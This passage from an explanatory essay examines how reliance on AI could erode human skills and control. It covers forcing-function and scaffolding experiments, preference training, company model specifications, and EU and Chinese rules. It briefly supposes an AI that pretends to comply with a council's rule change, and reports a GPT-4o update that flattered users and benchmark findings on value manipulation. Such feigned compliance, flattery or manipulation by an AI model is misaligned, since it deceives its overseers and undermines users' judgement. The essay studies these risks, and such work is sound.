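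These efforts count against the idea that comfort has already made people too passive to respond. They are weaker evidence that people will keep control, because companies can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead. Neither company promised to test whether its staff understand what AI has built for them. Jedlička says that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

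### What would show that people were losing control

Researchers have observed people relying on AI, checking a smaller share of its work and, in at least one company, letting it approve changes. They have not shown that those people have lost the ability to check. The claims that institutions would stop serving people they no longer needed, and that nobody could then reverse this, are inferences from history and economic reasoning.

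An outside expert could test whether staff still understand AI's work by asking them to explain a piece of it without help. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if staff could not explain a quarter of the projects, 17 randomly chosen interviews would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such project. If they could not explain 5 per cent, the same chance would require 90 interviews.

If the economy comes to need people less, this should show up in economic statistics. Labour's share of US income has stayed close to 60 per cent for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so a long, steep fall would be hard to miss. The fall would not show who had gained, because the money could be going to human shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also want researchers to measure how much AI systems spend without supervision and how many major company decisions are made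 mostly by AI. For governments, they suggest tracking how complicated laws become and whether voting still affects policy. Laws were becoming more complicated long before AI, so researchers would need to compare any increase with the earlier trend.

A single score could not show whether people still had enough influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a scale from 0, for no meaningful human influence, to 1, for strong influence, but notes that the number does not show how influence is divided among people. A country where every citizen had a modest say could get the same score as one where the owners of a single company decided everything.

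A low score also wouldn't prove that people had lost their influence permanently. The most direct way to find out is to try to recover it. The city council could turn off its housing system for a month and have officials allocate the flats themselves. If they did it badly, the council would know that they had lost the skill, though it might still be able to hire people who had it. The council could also order a change to the rules. If the system pretended to comply, that would suggest it had aims of its own. If the supplier refused, that would show the supplier had too much power. If nobody at the council knew who was allowed to give the order, the council would have lost control even though nobody had taken it.

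## Whether convenience can be kept without the loss

Few people would give up an AI assistant just to see what they can still do without it. Many researchers think they don't need to give it up, because the harm comes from how companies build assistants and how people use them. The learning experiments give this view some support. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a guided tutor largely avoided the harm that an unrestricted chatbot did to students' unaided mathematics. But a design that makes people think also requires some of the effort they wanted to save. Whether they can keep most of the convenience depends on how much effort it takes to prevent the harm and whether they will accept it.

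### Thinking before seeing the answer

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts a person making a decision so that she has to think before accepting an answer. Hospitals use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace in three-quarters of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

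When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the ingredient it named 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people with a forcing function. Forcing functions raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. But people without AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same meals, so the forcing functions undid slightly less than half of the harm.

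Across all the meals, whether the AI's suggestion was right or wrong, the forcing functions made almost no difference to accuracy. People who had them found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for people who saw the suggestion immediately and 42 per cent for people without AI. These averages imply that the forcing functions also led people to reject some good advice, reducing their accuracy when the AI was right from about 72 per cent to about 67. The extra thought is therefore most useful where following a bad suggestion does much more damage than ignoring a good one, as with a drug dose.

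Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Explanations are not a dependable alternative, since in five studies with 731 people they reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task oneself. *AI Watchdog* also found no test of whether forcing functions protect people from manipulation in long conversations, such as when someone asks an assistant about her marriage.

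### Questioning the AI's plan

Many people now ask AI for long reports, which they can't easily attempt themselves first without losing the convenience. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried making people examine the AI's plan for a piece of writing instead. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. The researchers had put a mistake in three of the plans, for example by leaving out an essential step.

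They divided people into four groups:

- The *Assumptions* group picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted.
- The *WhatIf* group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The *Both* group did the two exercises in turn.
- The *None* group just clicked a button to continue.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the Assumptions exercise was the most effective at reducing overreliance and did not add to people's mental load. But their experiment is better evidence that a poorly chosen exercise can be useless than that Assumptions helps. The Assumptions group accepted flawed work significantly less often than the WhatIf group, but not significantly less often than the group with no exercise. The results for accuracy, which also counted whether people wrongly criticised a sound plan, are even less clear. The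 Assumptions group had the highest average, but in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and tasks, its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group with no exercise.

Doing more exercises did not help either. People rated the Both condition as the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other group. A company that chose its design by asking users which questions they found useful would have picked the Both condition.

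### Better work and lower ratings

In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants on average trusted the AI about as much with forcing functions as without them, and were about as willing to use it often, but they found the forcing functions more complex. People often cite the experiment as showing that users dislike the designs that help them most. That claim rests mainly on a correlation: participants who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. This could mean that people dislike having to think, or that people who trust a system check it less.

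*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of a conflict between what helps people and what they like. The researchers asked 297 American workers to write two professional briefs with AI. Before the AI drafted the first brief, about half of the workers had to say who the reader was, what they wanted the reader to do and how to divide up the work. The others used an ordinary chatbot. Nobody had to answer the extra questions for the second brief.

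The questions improved the first brief by 0.09 points on a four-point scale, according to an AI judge. Human raters, who scored a fifth of the briefs, saw an improvement of 0.44 points. But workers with the questions took about 28 minutes instead of 16, found the task more demanding, and rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control of the AI, although they made more of the decisions.

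Some of the benefit lasted after the questions disappeared. Workers who had answered them wrote slightly better second briefs than the others in the same time, and gave the AI clearer instructions. Three days later, 65 per cent of them could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46 per cent of those who had used the ordinary chatbot. The lower figure may be a sign of how little attention people pay to work they do with AI. But only about half of the workers returned for the memory test, and Kewenig and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance.

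All of these workers still had AI for the second brief, so the experiment shows that a little friction can make people better at directing an assistant. It did not test whether friction helps them work without one.

Friction may also be least helpful to the people who need it most. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, forcing functions helped people find the right ingredient to replace, whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking. But only those who enjoyed it became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

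### Help that fades as skill grows

Teachers often give a beginner a lot of help and then gradually withdraw it, a method known as *scaffolding*. An AI tutor could do the same, so that a student gets an easy start without depending on the tutor permanently. But it is hard to know when the student is ready for less help. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) calls this the "fading" problem and points out that human teachers have it too.

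Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, built a programming tutor that adjusts its help to each decision in a task. Suppose a student is writing a program to calculate bus fares and has not decided whether the peak surcharge comes before or after the discount. The tutor first names the decision and says where to look. If she makes no progress, it gives a specific hint, then works through a similar problem, and finally makes the decision for her and explains why. Once she makes progress, it returns to the lightest kind of help.

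The researchers compared this adaptive tutor with one that answered every request and one that only asked questions unless a student gave up or stayed stuck for a long time. Each of 131 adults used all three. They put about as much effort into planning with the adaptive tutor as with the question-only tutor, and more than with the one that answered every request. Their average frustration was 2.0 out of 5 with the tutor that answered every request, 2.4 with the adaptive tutor and 2.7 with the question-only tutor. The adaptive tutor gave the full solution in 6 per cent of sessions, compared with 16 per cent for the question-only tutor, whose users gave up more often.

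This is encouraging evidence that people will tolerate help that makes them think, provided it doesn't leave them stuck. Hou and colleagues did not test anyone later without a tutor, so their results don't show whether people learn more. They also analysed only people who completed all three tasks.

The tutor also often had to guess whether a student was ready for less help. The researchers examined what students had done before 515 of the tutor's reductions in help, and in only 282 cases had the student answered its question. In the other cases, students had usually just pasted in a new plan or program. A long, thoughtful reply was no better a sign of readiness than a short one. It mattered more whether the reply addressed the decision the student needed help with.

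The clearest test of fading is *From Scaffolding to Internalization* (2026), in which people learned chest compressions with visual and physical guidance. Those who had full guidance throughout did slightly better immediately after training, but those whose guidance had faded did better 30 days later. The experiment was small, and pressing on a chest at the right depth is very different from judging an argument. But it shows why Hou and colleagues need a later test, since a test given only right after training would have favored full guidance.

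Other proposals have even less evidence. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes a workplace tool that restricts help once a learner starts a project alone, but says this has not been validated as a way to gradually withdraw help. Xu and colleagues suggest that several AI agents should show users their disagreements instead of settling on one answer, so that a person has to judge between them. They present this as a research plan, not a tested design. The experiment by Chiang and colleagues, in which a chatbot argued against an AI's recommendation, comes closest to testing this idea.

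### Why a company might leave friction out

The way companies train assistants may undo even a design that works. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Training then rewards the assistant for answers that this model scores highly. Someone who compares two answers for a minute can see which is clearer or more pleasant, but not which would leave her better able to write the next report herself.

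In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had together weakened the part of training that kept flattery in check. Users had seemed to like the new version in trials before its release.

Training on approval does not always have this effect. Users tended to rate disempowering conversations well, but the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not favour disempowering replies. Companies can also ask people to rate an answer a month later, or pay experts to judge whether it taught the user anything. Both methods are slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

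Competition adds to the problem. Suppose a company gave its customers the questions that Kewenig and colleagues tested. Their results suggest that customers would produce better briefs but take longer over the first one and think less of the product. If a rival offered the same model without the questions, many would probably switch. The company would also have trouble showing customers what they had gained, since few people write the same brief both with and without the questions.

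The incentive is weaker when the person who pays is not the person who uses the assistant. A school wants its pupils to pass exams without AI, and a hospital may have to compensate patients if its doctors approve a machine's mistakes. Both have a reason to buy a product that their pupils or doctors find slightly annoying. OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, which guides students with questions, and Anthropic offers a similar mode for Claude. Students can switch ChatGPT's study mode off at any time, so OpenAI loses few customers by offering it, but it does little to protect a student whose essay is due the next morning.

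### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when this is not in their real interest, but that reliance is acceptable when a person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should act differently if she has said that she wants to improve. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support and also care that the person has other people to turn to. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

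This is close to an endorsement account of autonomy and has the same difficulty, since Claude's help may have shaped what a person would endorse. Claude also usually has to guess from a conversation what the person would endorse.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users or steer them towards an agenda, and to help them explore questions from different points of view. In October 2025, it added a section on people's ties to the real world, which discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. These passages deal more with manipulation and attachment than with skills, so a model could follow them fully and still write all of a student's essays.

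Published aims are weak evidence of what the models do. The most relevant independent test is *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon, Daniel Samuelson, Jacob Haimes and Jacy Reese Anthis. They measured whether assistants encourage learning, leave important decisions to the user and avoid manipulating her values, among other things. They found low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between companies. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation.

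AI models wrote the test questions and graded the replies, so the scores depend partly on those models' judgment. The test also predates Anthropic's 2026 constitution. It could not show how an assistant treats someone who has consulted it every day for a year. To study that, outside researchers would need access to long histories of real use, which the companies hold.

### What the law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. The law could apply to a chatbot that tricked a lonely pensioner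 into giving away her savings, but almost certainly not to an honest assistant that made her worse at managing her own money.

Article 14 addresses the problem of convenience more directly. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess loan applicants. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

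Awareness of the risk may not be enough. Warning people that a writing assistant was slanted did not stop it from changing their opinions, and a loan officer who knows about automation bias may still have 200 applications to approve by Friday and too little time to check each one. The law would do more if regulators expected companies to test their overseers with deliberate errors and show that they catch them, though it would still not cover most of what people ask ChatGPT at home.

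China has gone further on emotional dependence. Its rules on human-like AI interaction services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. In its December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or making them addicted. The draft also required providers to assess users' dependence and intervene in serious cases, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily.

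A time limit is easy to enforce but a crude measure of dependence. A man who writes a novel with a chatbot for three hours would get a reminder, while a woman who asks it forty quick questions a day about what to say to her husband would not. To assess dependence properly, a company has to watch its users' moods and habits closely. That gives the company, and a government that can demand its records, more of the knowledge needed to manipulate its users.

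### Whether friction is paternalism

Mill complained that his contemporaries followed custom instead of thinking for themselves, but he would probably have opposed forcing them to think. He argued in *On Liberty* that society may restrict an adult's freedom to prevent harm to others, but not just for her own good. On this view, an assistant that answers an adult's question with another question treats her like a pupil. She may have thought about the subject for years and only want the date of a battle. Such obstacles are also hardest on people with little time or energy, such as a carer filling in forms at midnight.

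The objection doesn't apply to every kind of friction. Article 14 mainly protects the loan applicant, not the officer who would like to approve the AI's recommendation without reading it. Mill also exempted children, who are still developing the judgment he wanted adults to use. The objection is strongest against friction that a company or government imposes on adults in their private affairs.

Defenders of friction can reply that people may choose it for themselves in advance, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. A woman learning Spanish could tell her assistant not to translate anything until she has tried, and to make her wait a day before changing the setting. If she asks for a translation that evening without trying first and the assistant refuses, it is holding her to her own plan. On Frankfurt's account, this can make her more autonomous,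 because it helps her act on the desire she wants to act on. She would still need an exception for emergencies, such as a conversation with a Spanish doctor.

Some evidence suggests that people want AI that supports their thinking but don't stick to using it that way unaided. In *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) analysed 49 essays about AI by students at three schools in Switzerland. In 26 essays, students asked for this kind of support, such as feedback that doesn't give the solution. Yet Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off an assistant's guardrails when they had the option. The two studies involved different students, but praising effort in an essay is easier than choosing to make that effort during homework.

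Commitments of this kind have worked elsewhere. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered bank customers in the Philippines an account that locked their money until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. About 28 per cent accepted. After a year, savings in the whole group offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a control group. But people do not always choose their own limits well. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch found in 2002 that people who set their own deadlines did better than those with a single deadline at the end, but worse than those given evenly spaced deadlines by the researchers.

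A commitment to use AI less is also easier to get around than a locked bank account. The woman learning Spanish can open a rival's translation app in seconds, so her setting reminds her of her intention more than it restrains her. That may be enough for someone who only needs a moment to remember what she intended.

Companies could ask every new user which tasks she wants to keep doing herself, instead of assuming that she wants an instant answer to everything. That would respect her choice more than any default the company picked, easy or difficult. But most of the bank's customers turned down the restricted account, and most users might also turn down the chance to do more themselves. Mill could accept that result. It would not reassure someone who mainly worries about an electorate that has stopped thinking, because the people who chose to keep doing tasks themselves would probably be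 those who already liked to think.
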